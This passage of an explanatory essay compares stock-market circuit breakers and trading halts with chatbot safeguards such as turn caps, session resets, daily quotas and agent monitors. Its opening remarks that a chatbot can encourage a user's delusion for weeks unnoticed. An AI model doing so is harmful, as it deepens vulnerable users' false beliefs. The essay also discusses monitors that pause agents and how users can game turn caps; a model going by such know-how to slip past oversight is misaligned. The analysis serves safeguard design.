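Chatbot misbehavior is also often harder to see than a fall in prices. An exchange can detect a 7% drop in an index immediately, but a chatbot can encourage a delusion for weeks before anyone else reads the conversation. Research on better triggers, such as those based on volatility or the bid-ask spread, therefore applies only to faults that software can detect. The warning about before-and-after comparisons matters more here, because an operator counting alarming screenshots has much less data than a researcher with every price.

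When a market reopens after a halt, traders still have the past prices and news, and they can place new orders while they wait. In Tokyo, such orders helped reverse part of the price move before trading began. A session reset discards information, so the good results from pauses and auctions are little evidence of whether resets work. A trading halt is more like a rate limit, which leaves the conversation in place, including any bad replies.

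The laboratory result that a freeze helped when students received accurate signals is more useful here, because it supports starting the new session with reliable information instead of none. Operators can also keep what a reset removes. Anthropic's system for running agents stores a full log of each session outside the context, and the model can look up earlier events in it. The software in Devoto and colleagues' tests also archived the original text, and GPT-6.1 Sol went back to it after 19% of its summaries. An archive protects against losing facts, but the model can also retrieve old mistakes from it.

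Finally, a circuit breaker responds to a measured signal, while most caps count turns. The trading pauses that studies found beneficial followed unusual price moves, so those studies are weak support for a cap that mostly interrupts harmless conversations. They are more relevant to a stop like OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents, which pauses a session when it detects signs of trouble. Counting turns also weakens the magnet effect, since the count rises by one per turn however anxious the user becomes. But it strengthens the concern about gaming because users can know exactly when the stop will come, and someone who knows that a conversation will end at turn 20 can save it at turn 19.

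Traders rush more before long closures than before short halts, and this is the market finding most likely to carry over to chatbots. Someone who reaches a conversation cap can usually start a new conversation within seconds, so a cap should cause little rushing. A daily quota gives people more reason to rush, and a permanent ban gives them the most. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors four weeks in advance, but its two-hour daily limit would have restrained any last-minute surge.
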